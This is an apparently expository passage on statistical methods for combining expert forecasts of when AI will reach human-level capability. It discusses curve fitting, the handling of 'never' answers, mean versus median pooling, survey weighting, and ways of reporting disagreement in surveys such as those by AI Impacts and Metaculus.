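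A fitted curve can ignore "never" even when a respondent writes it down. Suppose someone in the fixed-probabilities framing answers 10 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, which Grace and colleagues would enter as 100,000,000 years. A gamma curve can pass exactly through the first two points, but it then gives practically 100% at 100 million years instead of the respondent's 90%. Grace and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared errors, and this miss adds only 0.1², or 0.01. Any gamma curve that was still at 90% after 100 million years would miss the other two points by much more. The best fit therefore disregards the "never" and reaches 90% in roughly 150 years.

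If someone instead answers 30 years for 10% and "never" for both 50% and 90%, the best-fitting gamma curve reaches only about 16% after a thousand years, so in practice it preserves their doubt that the event will ever happen. But it also gives an oddly high chance of about 6% in the first year, because only a very stretched gamma curve can rise so slowly later.

This hardly affects the combined forecast on the question about tasks. Only about four people in the fixed-probabilities framing seem to have written "never" for 90%, too few to move a linear pool by even half a percentage point. The fixed-years framing probably hides more doubt. When asked about occupations, at least 15% of the people in that framing gave a 0% chance even for 50 years ahead. A gamma curve must rise eventually, but three answers of 0% can't determine when, because they fit a curve centred on 2150 as well as one centred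 on 3000.

The remedy is to give each person's curve a ceiling. If *q* is the probability a person gives to "never" and *G*(*t*) is a gamma curve, the analyst can use

*F*(*t*) = (1 − *q*)*G*(*t*)

Three points are rarely enough to estimate *q* along with *k* and *θ*, so the pollster should ask for *q* directly, as Dreksler and colleagues did. The AI researchers' answers averaged 29%, so a linear pool would level off at 71%.

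### How much the fitting matters

Adamczewski also objects that a gamma curve, which has two adjustable numbers, can match two points but generally not three, so it departs from people's answers even at the years or probabilities they were asked about. About half of the fits were acceptable or better, and some of the rest were poor. When a curve couldn't match all three points, it tended to match two closely and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point.

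He traces this to the loss function, which measures error. Squared error treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad everywhere, even though moving from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of being wrong to a sixth, a much bigger change than moving from 50% to 55%. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which made the odds 777 times higher than the respondent's.

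A better measure, in his view, is the log loss. For a respondent's probabilities *pᵢ* and the fitted probabilities *p̂ᵢ*, it is

*L* = −Σ [*pᵢ* log *p̂ᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*) log(1 − *p̂ᵢ*)]

Log loss grows without limit as the curve approaches certainty where the respondent was unsure, so the fit can no longer ignore an outer point. But it still handles "never" badly. For the respondent who answered 10 years, 50 years and "never", it forces the gamma curve to stay below 100% for 100 million years. The curve then has to give a chance of more than 25% within ten years, where the respondent said 10%, and only about 31% within fifty, where they said 50%. A curve without a ceiling below 100% fails under either measure, because log loss makes it miss the early answers and the other measure makes it miss the last one.

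Adamczewski also replaced the gamma with flexible curves of his own design, which pass exactly through all three points. The method behind them is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves. He also tried other standard families, including the Weibull and the generalised gamma. These changes had little effect on the combined forecast, and changing the loss function had hardly any. He did not fully understand why, but suggested that most of the individual fits were good enough for the errors to matter little.

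That is reassuring about the published estimate of 2047, but less so about the effect of belief in "never". The Weibull and generalised gamma curves also approach 100% eventually, so swapping one for another can't show what a ceiling below 100% would change. The later points on the combined curve depend most on the shape of the fitted curves. Fixed-years respondents gave no answers beyond 40 or 50 years ahead, so for half the sample, everything after 2073 at the latest is extrapolated.

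### Mean or median

Replacing the mean of the curves with their median has a much larger effect. Adamczewski compared the two on tasks, on all occupations, and on four single occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). In every case, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. This makes the group look more certain about when the event will happen.

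An invented example with five people shows how this happens. For an early year, they give 0%, 0%, 5%, 30% and 90%. The median is 5%, but the 90% answer raises the mean to 25%. For a late year, they give 20%, 80%, 95%, 100% and 100%. The median is 95%, but the 20% answer lowers the mean to 79%. On the occupations question, a sizeable minority still gives low probabilities for the year 2500, when most respondents' curves are close to 100%.

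Adamczewski chose the median for his headline result for convenience, since it gives the same curve in both directions. He rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low" and calls the mean of probabilities a reasonable option. He has high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, but describes their effect as minimal.

There is a good case for the mean. An analyst who considered each respondent equally likely to have the right curve would use the mean as their own probability. The mean also reflects minority views. If 40% of researchers are sure that the event will happen by 2040 and the other 60% are sure that it won't, the mean is 40% and the median is 0%. A ministry that planned on 0% would be ignoring that minority.

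Unlike the median, the mean also works consistently for any period. For example, the pooled chance that the event falls in the 2040s is the average of the chances people give to that decade.

Another advantage of a linear pool is that its squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. In the example of A and B, the pool gives 30% by 2035. If the event happens by then, A's squared error is 0.25 and B's is 0.81, an average of 0.53, while the pool's is 0.49. If it doesn't happen, the average is 0.13 and the pool's error is 0.09. The median's error can be larger than the average. If three people give 0%, 0% and 100% and the event happens, their average squared error is 0.67 and the median's is 1.

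One drawback of the mean is that it responds weakly to confident answers. Adamczewski measured this by comparing the mean of the curves with a winsorized geometric mean of odds, which raises very low probabilities to a lower limit and reduces very high ones to an upper limit. The two roughly matched when the limits were about 10% and 90%, so using the mean is close to treating every probability below 10% as 10% and every one above 90% as 90%. He considers this extreme, given that half of the respondents had been asked for their 10% and 90% dates.

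The mean seems the better choice for a planner, because ignoring a large and confident minority is a worse mistake than using a forecast that is too spread out. The median is still useful for describing the middle of expert opinion, as long as nobody takes its narrower curve as evidence that the date is fairly certain.

### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues published one date for tasks and another for occupations. Adamczewski pooled the two sets of answers. More people had answered the question about tasks, so he resampled the answers about occupations to give both questions equal weight.

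| Answers pooled | Rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, as published | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, as published | Mean | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both, in Adamczewski's version | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

For occupations, Adamczewski's own table puts the 50% point at 2110, but his text and Grace and colleagues both give 2116.

The merged forecast reaches 20% in 2048, a year after the published forecast for tasks reaches 50%. Merging accounts for nearly all of the move in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073, because his method gives a 50% date very similar to the published one for each question on its own. The change of rule also matters at the upper end. The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either published curve does, which could not happen if he had averaged those two curves.

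The gap between the two published forecasts, one for machines that can do every task and one for full automation of occupations, grows from 20 years at the 20% point to 69 at the 50% point and 733 at the 80% point. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the 50% date for occupations was more than sixty years later.

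*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the gap look less strange than it is. Grace and colleagues asked about every task, but the paper describes their earlier milestone in the words of Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 poll, which asked about matching a typical human in most professions. That would clearly be easier than beating everyone in all professions, so a gap would be natural.

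They offer several possible explanations. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for the four single occupations, then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case may have led them to give later dates for all occupations together. Some may have pictured physical work, which the word "task" brings to mind less readily. Others may have given the date when employers would replace people, although the question was only about when machines could do the work.

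The missing assumption about disruption is unlikely to explain much. By 2051 the forecast is at least 50% for tasks and 20% for occupations. If expected disruptions explained the whole difference, and were independent of progress in AI, respondents must have thought there was at least a 60% chance of a disruption severe enough to stop that progress before 2051. The order of the questions is a more likely explanation, and AI Impacts could test it by asking some people about full automation first.

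Whether to merge the answers depends on what caused the gap between them. If the two questions describe one event and the answers differ only because of the wording, neither date should be used alone, and Adamczewski's merged curve is a fair compromise. He adds that Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings, which also give very different dates, so they can't object to merging framings on principle. If people understood the questions differently, for example taking one to be about what machines can do and the other about what employers will adopt, the merged curve doesn't forecast either. The merged curve also mixes probabilities that assume undisrupted science with others that don't.

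Adamczewski is moderately confident in merging. He acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable" instead of divided, and he agrees that the separate results should remain available. Showing the two separate curves beside the merged one would let readers judge.

The gap persisted in the December 2024 wave, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the 50% date was 2098 for occupations, 56 years after the 2042 date for tasks, and the researchers still had no clear explanation. The pooling rule is not stated with the dates, so it is unclear whether they come from the mean or the median of the curves.

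Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future survey waves, but the code can compute either a mean or a median curve. The 50% dates can't show which was used, since both gave nearly the same dates in 2023. The 20% and 80% dates would be more informative because a median curve should reach 20% later and 80% earlier than a mean curve of the same answers, particularly for tasks.

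## Choosing the weights

Every pooling rule gives each person a weight, and so far those weights have been equal. Analysts use unequal weights for several unrelated reasons. A pollster who reached too few older people can count each of them more heavily so that the sample resembles the public. Someone who wants an accurate forecast may give more weight to people with a good forecasting record. Forecasting platforms give more weight to recent answers, and analysts who merge several surveys often give more to the larger ones.

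Weights that suit one of these purposes may not suit another. For example, a poll of public opinion should weight retired people according to their share of the population, but their share of the population doesn't make them good at predicting AI.

### Matching the public

Pollsters often match a sample to the public by raking. They adjust the weights to fit one known feature of the population at a time, and repeat the cycle until the weighted sample fits all of them.

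In an invented poll of 100 adults, 60 are under 50 and 60 have a degree. In the population, half of adults are under 50 and 40% have a degree. The table shows the total weight of each group at each step.

| Group | People polled | After fitting age | After fitting education | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 40 | 33.3 | 22.9 | 24.1 |
| Under 50, no degree | 20 | 16.7 | 24.0 | 25.9 |
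| 50 or over, degree | 20 | 25.0 | 17.1 | 15.9 |
| 50 or over, no degree | 20 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 34.1 |

The analyst first multiplies the weight of everyone under 50 by 50/60 and that of everyone else by 50/40. The age shares now match their targets, but people with a degree still have 58.3% of the weight. Multiplying their weights by 40/58.3 and the others' by 60/41.7 corrects this, but it lowers the share of people under 50 to 46.9%. After a second round of both steps, each share is within a tenth of a percentage point of its target. Each younger graduate then has a weight of 0.60, and each older person without a degree has a weight of 1.71.

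Raking requires only the population total for each feature, not for every combination. Five or six features would produce hundreds of combinations, many with no respondents. The Sentience Institute raked the responses to its AIMS survey, so its median forecast that sentient AI will arrive in five years is a weighted one.

Weighting can have a modest effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026 and weighted their answers to national figures for characteristics including age, sex, race, education and region. Weighting lowered the share of people who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month from 37% to about 34%, and raised the share who had not used it at all from 19% to 21%.

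Such weights correct only for the features the analyst includes. If people who are excited about AI are more willing to answer polls about it, at every age and level of education, the weighted forecast will still lean towards their views.

Dropping answers can also undo the match between the weighted sample and the population. Suppose that half of the older people without a degree in the invented poll answer "don't know" to the timeline question. If the analyst drops these answers, people aged 50 or over fall from 50% of the weight to 40%. Raking the remaining answers again restores the 50%, but this assumes that the people who gave a date think like those who didn't.

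### The cost of unequal weights

Unequal weights usually increase sampling error, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The design effect measures this increase by dividing the variance of a result (the square of its typical sampling error) by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. The Annenberg Public Policy Center gives a design effect of 1.67, so its 1,320 respondents provide about as much information as a simple random sample of 790 people (1,320 / 1.67). The margin of error for a percentage is 3.48 points. With a design effect of 1, it would have been about 2.7.

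A common approximation for the part of the cost that comes from the weights is

effective sample size = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

For the 100 people in the raking example, this gives about 84. Pollsters sometimes limit the largest weights to reduce the loss, but the sample then matches the public less closely.

Weighting a public poll is usually worth the loss in effective sample size, because a larger sample would not remove the bias from reaching the wrong mix of people. But a timeline poll often has a few extreme answers, and a large weight on one of them can make the average much less reliable than the effective sample size suggests.

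### A heavy weight on "never"

The table shows the mean for the ten-person poll, in years, with the "don't know" answer left out and "10 or more" coded as 10. The person who said "never" has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and everyone else has a weight of 1.

| Code for "never" | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 24.8 | 31.6 |
| 1,000 | 116.4 | 204.8 | 277.1 |
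| Median, with any of these codes | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Doubling the weight of the "never" answer adds about four months to the mean if "never" is coded as 10 years, 8.4 years if it is coded as 100, and 88 years if it is coded as 1,000. The other eight answers average 6 years, and doubling the weight raises the share of "never" from 1/9 to 2/10, so the mean rises by the change in share times the difference between the code and 6. An analyst who varies the code and the weights one at a time can miss how much they move the result together.

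The median also depends on who gets the heavy weights, although the code has no effect on it. With a weight of 2, the total weight is 10 and the running total reaches exactly 5 at the answer of 6 years, so the median is 7 years, halfway between 6 and the next answer, 8.

### Weighting by past accuracy

Pollsters who want a forecast rather than a measure of public opinion can give more weight to people whose earlier forecasts were accurate. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model, which he developed around 1990. Experts estimate the quantity of interest and other quantities from their field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst scores each expert on these other quantities and uses the scores as weights.

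A typical study asks for three points of each expert's distribution, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Let *pᵢ* be these expected shares, *sᵢ* the shares that actually occur, and *N* the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is approximately

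*C* = P(χ² > 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*))

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. With 20 questions, three invented experts might score as follows.

| True values in the four intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 |
| 2, 9, 7, 2 | 0.57 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 |

Half of the true values fell outside the third expert's 90% ranges, which is a clear case of overconfidence.

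Weighting by calibration alone would favor experts who give very wide ranges, so Cooke also computes an information score. It measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a background distribution, such as an even spread over the plausible range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a threshold get a weight of zero. Calibration dominates the product. Even if the third expert had twice the second's information score, the third's product would still be about 2,000 times smaller than the second's.

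In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of 320 experts had a calibration score below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, and half scored below 0.005. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. Performance weights gave the best combined score in 26 studies, equal weights in three and quantile averaging in four. The quantile average had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 studies.

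That comparison favours performance weights, because it sets and tests the weights on the same questions. It is fairer to set the weights on some of the questions and score the result on the rest. Cooke's colleagues did this for every possible split of the questions. The performance-weighted forecasts became less well calibrated, but they still beat equal weights, and their lead grew with the number of questions used to set the weights.

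By contrast, McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, report that advanced methods, including weighting by past performance, are only marginally better than equal weights, and that researchers have not agreed on a best method. But the five works they cite for the small gain date from 1971 to 1999, so none could have used the 33 later studies. At the same time, nearly all the evidence from real expert panels comes from people who use Cooke's model themselves.

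Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, provides a test on a much larger scale. Alongside its ordinary community forecast, it used to publish the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users by their record. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a score of 0.107 for the weighted forecast and 0.108 for the community forecast. In the discussion of *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the scores for all questions are 0.122 and 0.127.

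Even this small gain may not come from the weights. *Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best*, another forum post, reports that the algorithm also pushed the combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which can improve them by itself. Metaculus retired the weighted forecast in November 2024.

Pollsters can also use substitutes that are easier to get than a track record, but these look worse. In a few of Cooke's studies the experts rated one another, and those rated highly tended to perform worse. Weighting experts by how often others cite their work did about as well as equal weights, which is a reason not to give AI researchers extra weight just because they are widely cited.

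### From next year to 2060

To weight a timeline poll by accuracy, a pollster would have to score people on questions that resolve soon, such as how well AI systems will do on a given test next year. It is much less certain whether skill on those questions extends to predicting a date decades away.

In one of Cooke's early studies, experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance on questions from their own field, which is why he insists on test questions from the field. A question about next year's test results has the right subject but a very different time span. The out-of-sample results show only that skill on some test questions carries over to other test questions, because the quantity a study is about seldom becomes known in time to check.

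Some skill probably carries over from short-term to long-term forecasts. People whose ranges are far too narrow for next year are likely to make the same mistake for 2060, and reducing their weight should make the combined forecast less overconfident. But someone can do very well on one-year questions by extending recent trends, while the date of human-level AI may depend on whether those trends last, or on laws and investment that one-year questions don't cover.

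Twenty questions about AI progress in the same year are also not independent tests. If progress is faster than most people expected, those who expect early dates for everything will do well on nearly all of them, and the weights will then favour early dates for human-level AI. That might be correct, but it would be based on little more than one observation.

A good overall forecasting record can differ widely from the record on one subject. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that the site's community forecast did better than 99.5% of entrants in a 2023 forecasting tournament, and that events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But in one tally, Metaculus' average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.126 on all questions and 0.237 on questions about AI. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The AI questions may have been harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the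 forecasters lack skill, but it gives little reason to trust their general record when weighting their predictions of AI dates.

An analyst can check whether performance weights would matter before arguing about them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the experts' and superforecasters' conditional medians for AGI were only three years apart. The combined median would stay between those two dates however much extra weight the superforecasters got as a group. Changing the definition of AGI would probably matter far more than reweighting the two groups.

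### Recent answers on Metaculus

Polls take place within a few weeks, but a forecasting question can stay open for years while people join, revise their answers or lose interest. Metaculus therefore gives recent forecasts more weight. It takes each person's latest standing forecast, numbers them from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. For yes-or-no questions, the community forecast is the weighted median of the probabilities. For dates, it comes from a linear pool, which averages everyone's distributions using the same recency weights.

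These weights favor recent forecasts more than they appear to. With 100 standing forecasts, the newest 12 have half of the total weight. By August 2026, about 1,900 people had answered Metaculus's question on the first general AI system, and the community date was 2033, according to Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, a collection of forecasts from the research firm AIMultiple. If all 1,900 forecasts were still standing, the newest 60 or so would have half of the weight, and the effective sample size would be about 170 people.

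Many of those forecasts have probably been withdrawn. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed (three years for a question open for 30), unless the user updates or reaffirms it. The number of people who have ever answered is therefore a poor guide to how many people's forecasts the current predicted date reflects.

Withdrawals can also move the forecast even when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus's guide, three people give 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community forecast is 60%. When the person who gave 60% withdraws, the forecast falls to 50%. Leaving "never" answers out of a mean creates a false trend in the same way, by changing whose answers count.

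Recency weights make sense when news makes old forecasts obsolete, and a three-year-old forecast about AI is likely to be out of date. They are less useful when recent forecasters are mostly reacting to the same headline. They also give someone who revises every week more influence than someone who thought carefully last year and still holds the same view but hasn't reaffirmed it.

Metaculus avoids inventing a number for "never". If a date question has an open upper end, users can place part of their probability beyond the last date on the scale. That part covers both "very late" and "never", which can't be separated afterwards, but neither can pull the median to an absurd year.

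### Merging surveys into one date

When several surveys ask the same population the same question at about the same time, weighting them by number of respondents is sensible because the result is practically the same as that of one larger survey. Merged AI timelines rarely meet these conditions.

Cem Dilmegani of AIMultiple has produced several editions of such a merger. *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* (2025) counts 8,590 predictions. *AGI/Singularity* (2026) counts 9,800 in its February edition and 10,000 in its November edition. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* described an earlier edition as an analysis of "thousands of expert opinions". But in the February edition, about 4,900 of the predictions came from surveys of researchers, and most of the others from websites where anyone can take part.

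Dilmegani sorts the predictions into researchers' surveys, individual predictions, and prediction markets, and plots a weighted average for each year within each category instead of averaging everything into a single date. This keeps a survey from 2012 out of the average for 2023. But if a category has only one survey in a year, the average is just that survey's result, and the line on the graph joins surveys that asked different questions.

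A reader asked Dilmegani's team why researchers expected AGI by 2045 in 2012 but by 2068 in 2018. Sıla Ermut, who worked on the page, replied that researchers had probably come to appreciate how difficult general intelligence is. A simpler explanation is that the surveys asked about different milestones. The 2012–13 poll asked about a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, while the 2018 survey asked about systems able to do 99% of the tasks that people are paid for, which is much harder. Because the respondents also differed, the two dates can't show that anyone became more cautious.

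Averaging within a year has the same problem. For August 2026, Dilmegani lists Metaculus dates of 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system (1,800 participants), 2029 for a long Turing test (180) and 2033 for the first general AI system (1,900). Weighting them by participants gives a date between 2030 and 2031, which isn't a forecast of any of the three events. That date would become earlier if more people answered the "weakly general" question, even if nobody changed an answer. Some people presumably answered all three questions, so a simple count of predictions includes them three times.

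An average date does not show how many people answered "never". In a 2019 survey of 32 experts, 45% gave a date before 2060, 34% gave a later one and 21% said "never". The median is after 2060 if "never" counts as later than every date, but before 2060 if the analyst drops those answers, because 57% of the remaining answers are before 2060. Dilmegani reports the 21% but does not explain how he treats them in his average. He also lists the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050, which is a conditional median.

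A single large survey can also decide the result. Dilmegani gives a 50% date and the number of respondents for eight expert surveys between 2009 and 2026. He does not merge them into a single date, but the table does, to show how much each choice matters. It uses 2040, the overall median, for the 2012–13 poll.

| How the eight surveys are merged | Date |
|---|---|
| Weighted by the number of respondents Dilmegani gives | 2050 |
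| Same, with 2040 for the 2023 AI Impacts survey | 2047 |
| Same, with that survey's date for occupations, 2116 | 2088 |
| Same, with 170 respondents in the 2012–13 poll instead of 550 | 2051 |
| Every survey counts equally | 2054 |

The 2023 survey has 2,778 of the roughly 5,100 respondents, or 54% of the weight, so an error in its date has a large effect on the merged date. The February edition gave the survey's date as 2040, and the November edition has the correct date, 2047. That seven-year difference moves the merged date by almost four years. Using the same survey's forecast for occupations instead of tasks moves it by 38 years.

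Dilmegani also writes that 550 people answered the 2012–13 poll, but Müller and Bostrom sent 549 invitations and received 170 responses, so the table uses 170. If his weights use the higher number, that poll counts more than three times as much as it should. That changes the average here by only a year, because the 2023 survey is much larger.

Sample size also doesn't measure forecasting skill. Dilmegani lists a January 2026 forecast by eight members of Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2041. If we merged their forecast with the 2023 survey and weighted every person equally, these eight would have 0.3% of the weight.

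Statisticians who merge medical trials have a better rule for surveys that differ by more than chance. If *σ* is the spread of answers within a survey, *n* its number of respondents and *τ* the typical difference between surveys due to wording and other causes, each survey gets a weight proportional to

1 / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Suppose *σ* is 30 years and *τ* is 20, which is plausible given that a change of framing alone moved the 2023 answers by 17 years. The survey of 2,778 people should then count only 7% more than the survey of 32, whereas weighting by size would make it count 87 times as much.

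This rule still assumes that the surveys' errors are independent. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note that combining forecasts helps more when their errors are not highly correlated. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys asked nearly the same question of researchers who publish at the same kinds of conferences, and some people may have answered more than one. Averaging the three would mostly repeat the same errors. It would also hide the change between waves, and measuring that change is the main reason to repeat the question.

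## Reporting predictions that disagree

Once an analyst has chosen the codes, the pooling rule and the weights, the result is a date, usually with a range. The range may show how precisely the poll measured opinion, how much people disagree, or how unsure each person is. Readers who confuse these may overestimate how much experts agree or how confident they are.

### Three kinds of spread

Sampling error is how far a result would vary if the pollster surveyed another sample of the same population. Disagreement is the spread between different people's predictions. Individual uncertainty is the spread within one person's own probability distribution. Quadrupling the number of respondents halves the sampling error but does not reduce disagreement or individual uncertainty.

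Suppose a thousand people all give the event a 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 75% by 2080. They agree completely, but each of them is very unsure about the date. If instead 500 people are certain it will happen in 2030 and the other 500 are certain it will happen in 2080, the two groups disagree by 50 years even though nobody is unsure.

The ten-person poll shows how much people disagree but not how uncertain each person is, because each gave a single answer. The one who said 6 years may be sure of it to within a few months, or may think anything from 2 to 30 years is plausible.

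### Splitting the variance

If the analyst has a full distribution for each person, a standard identity separates disagreement from individual uncertainty. Let person *i* have weight *wᵢ* and a distribution with mean *μᵢ* and variance *σᵢ*², and let *M* = Σ*wᵢμᵢ* be the mean of the linear pool. The variance of the pool is then

Var = Σ *wᵢσᵢ*² + Σ *wᵢ*(*μᵢ* − *M*)²

The first sum is the average variance within people, and the second is the variance between their means. Drawing a date from the pool is equivalent to picking person *i* with probability *wᵢ* and then drawing a date from that person's distribution. The average squared date for person *i* is *σᵢ*² + *μᵢ*², so the average for the pool is Σ*wᵢ*(*σᵢ*² + *μᵢ*²). Subtracting *M*² gives the identity.

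In the earlier example, one person is sure of the 2030s and the other of the 2050s, and each spreads their probability evenly over the decade. Each person's distribution has a variance of 10²/12, or 8.3. Their means lie ten years on either side of 2045, so the variance between them is 100. The pool has a variance of 108.3, and disagreement accounts for 92% of it. Quantile averaging gives a much narrower distribution because it leaves this disagreement out.

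The identity fails if anyone gives "never" a positive probability, because the average wait is then infinite and the variance is not finite. Counting only the cases in which the event happens restores the identity but changes the weights. If A is certain the event will happen and B gives it a 40% chance, A has 1/1.4, or 71%, of the weight in the conditional pool and B has 29%. People who doubt the event count for less, so the conditional pool understates their disagreement with everyone else.

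A version for probabilities avoids this problem. If *pᵢ* is person *i*'s probability that the event happens by a given year and *p̄* is the weighted average, then

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + Σ *wᵢ*(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)²

Here "never" counts as a probability of 0%. If A and B give 50% and 10% by 2035, the total variance is 0.21, of which 0.17 comes from the uncertainty within each prediction and 0.04, or 19%, from the disagreement between them. If they give 100% and 40% by 2060, the total is still 0.21, but 0.12 comes from within each prediction and 0.09, or 43%, from disagreement.

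For dates, quantiles are easier to use and to explain. To show disagreement, the analyst finds the year in which each person's curve reaches 50% and publishes the quartiles of those years. To show individual uncertainty, the analyst measures how many years each person's curve takes to rise from 25% to 75% and publishes the median. A curve that levels off at 60% never reaches 75%, so its range has no upper end, but the median range stays finite if fewer than half of the curves fail to reach 75%. Unlike variances, these two ranges don't add up to a total.

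### Disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty

When a poll collects only one date per person, the spread of those dates may not be a good measure of how unsure the experts are. Economists have been able to test this because the professional forecasters in a long-running US survey give both a single figure and probabilities for ranges of values.

In 1987 Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros compared the spread of forecasters' single-figure predictions for inflation and output with the uncertainty in the forecasters' own distributions. The spread tended to understate the uncertainty. One likely reason is that forecasters read the same data and use similar models, so they can agree closely on a figure that they all consider doubtful.

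Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams returned to the same survey in 2009 and found that most forecasters' single figures were consistent with the centre of their own distributions. The exceptions tended to be rosier about the economy than the forecasters' own probabilities implied. They also warned against using the spread of single figures to measure uncertainty, because two people with identical distributions can give different figures if one reports the mean and the other the most likely value. This problem should matter even more in a timeline poll, because the mean, the median and the most likely year of a lopsided distribution can be decades apart.

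Paolo Giordani and Paul Söderlind found in 2003 that disagreement about inflation was a better guide to uncertainty than earlier work had suggested. But they had more than thirty years of regular surveys to compare. AI timeline polls have no such record, so an analyst can't assume that a narrow spread of dates means the respondents are confident.

### A narrow band around a wide range

The main plots in the AI Impacts papers show the average curve with a 95% bootstrap band, which measures sampling error. To make the band, the analyst repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the average curve each time. The band covers the middle 95% of the recalculated curves.

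The band is narrow because there were so many respondents. Probabilities between 0% and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 50 percentage points. For the 1,714 people who answered the 2023 question about tasks, the standard error of the average is therefore at most 50/√1,714, or 1.2 points, so the band extends at most about 2.4 points on either side of the average. The answers varied far more. In the fixed-years framing, the middle 70% of answers for 20 years ahead ran from 4% to 75%.

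Adamczewski accepts that the researchers interpreted the band correctly, but suspects that some casual readers misread it. The plots also include a few dozen thin lines for randomly chosen respondents. AI Impacts pointed to these lines in its summary of the 2023 results when it wrote that "individuals disagreed a lot". The lines show that people disagree, but readers can't tell from them how many people hold each view.

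He replaces the bootstrap band with a shaded area that covers the middle half of the individual curves. In his merged estimate for tasks and occupations, this area runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. He also tried wider areas, but one that covers 95% of the curves fills almost the entire plot. Of his four changes to the analysis, he is most confident in this one.

Some of the width comes from merging answers to two questions. In the fixed-years framing, the median probability for 20 years ahead was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations, so the merged range would probably be narrower if everyone had answered the same question. But the range from 4% to 75% comes from people who answered the same question in the same framing, so wording can't explain all of the disagreement.

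A plot can include both kinds of band if they are labeled in plain words. The label for the narrow band could be "where the average would probably fall if we polled other researchers", and the label for the wide band could be "half of the respondents' curves lie here".

### Opinion in two clusters

If 50 people give an event a 5% chance and another 50 give it 95%, the average, *p̄*, is 50%, although nobody gave that answer. A hundred people who all answer 50% have the same average, and *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) is 0.25 for both groups. Disagreement, measured as the variance of the answers, accounts for 81% of that 0.25 in the divided group and none of it in the other.

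The median also describes a divided group poorly. If half the group predicts 5% and the other half predicts 95%, the median is 50%, but it jumps to 5% or 95% if one person switches sides. The analyst should show a histogram, or state the size of each camp and what its members predict.

If everyone in a group answers 50%, nobody claims to know which outcome will happen, and a ministry can do little except prepare for both. If the group is split into two confident camps, the ministry can also ask each camp what evidence over the next few years would change its mind.

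Before describing a profession as polarised, the analyst should check whether the method produced the clusters. The 2023 forecasts for occupations cluster near 0% and near 100% in the fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100, but people in the fixed-years framing answered only for dates up to 2073. Their median for 2073 was 10%, and 85% of them gave 60% or less, which looks like one sceptical group with a long tail. In the fixed-probabilities framing, half of the respondents expected a 90% chance within 100 years, and at least 15% expected it within 35. So the cluster near 100% is probably made up largely of people in the fixed-probabilities framing, and the fitted curves push it further towards certainty. Adamczewski did not find such a strong split in the answers about tasks.

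### Fifty-nine AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) polled the people due to attend. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the results for the 59 who agreed to publication. It defines AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

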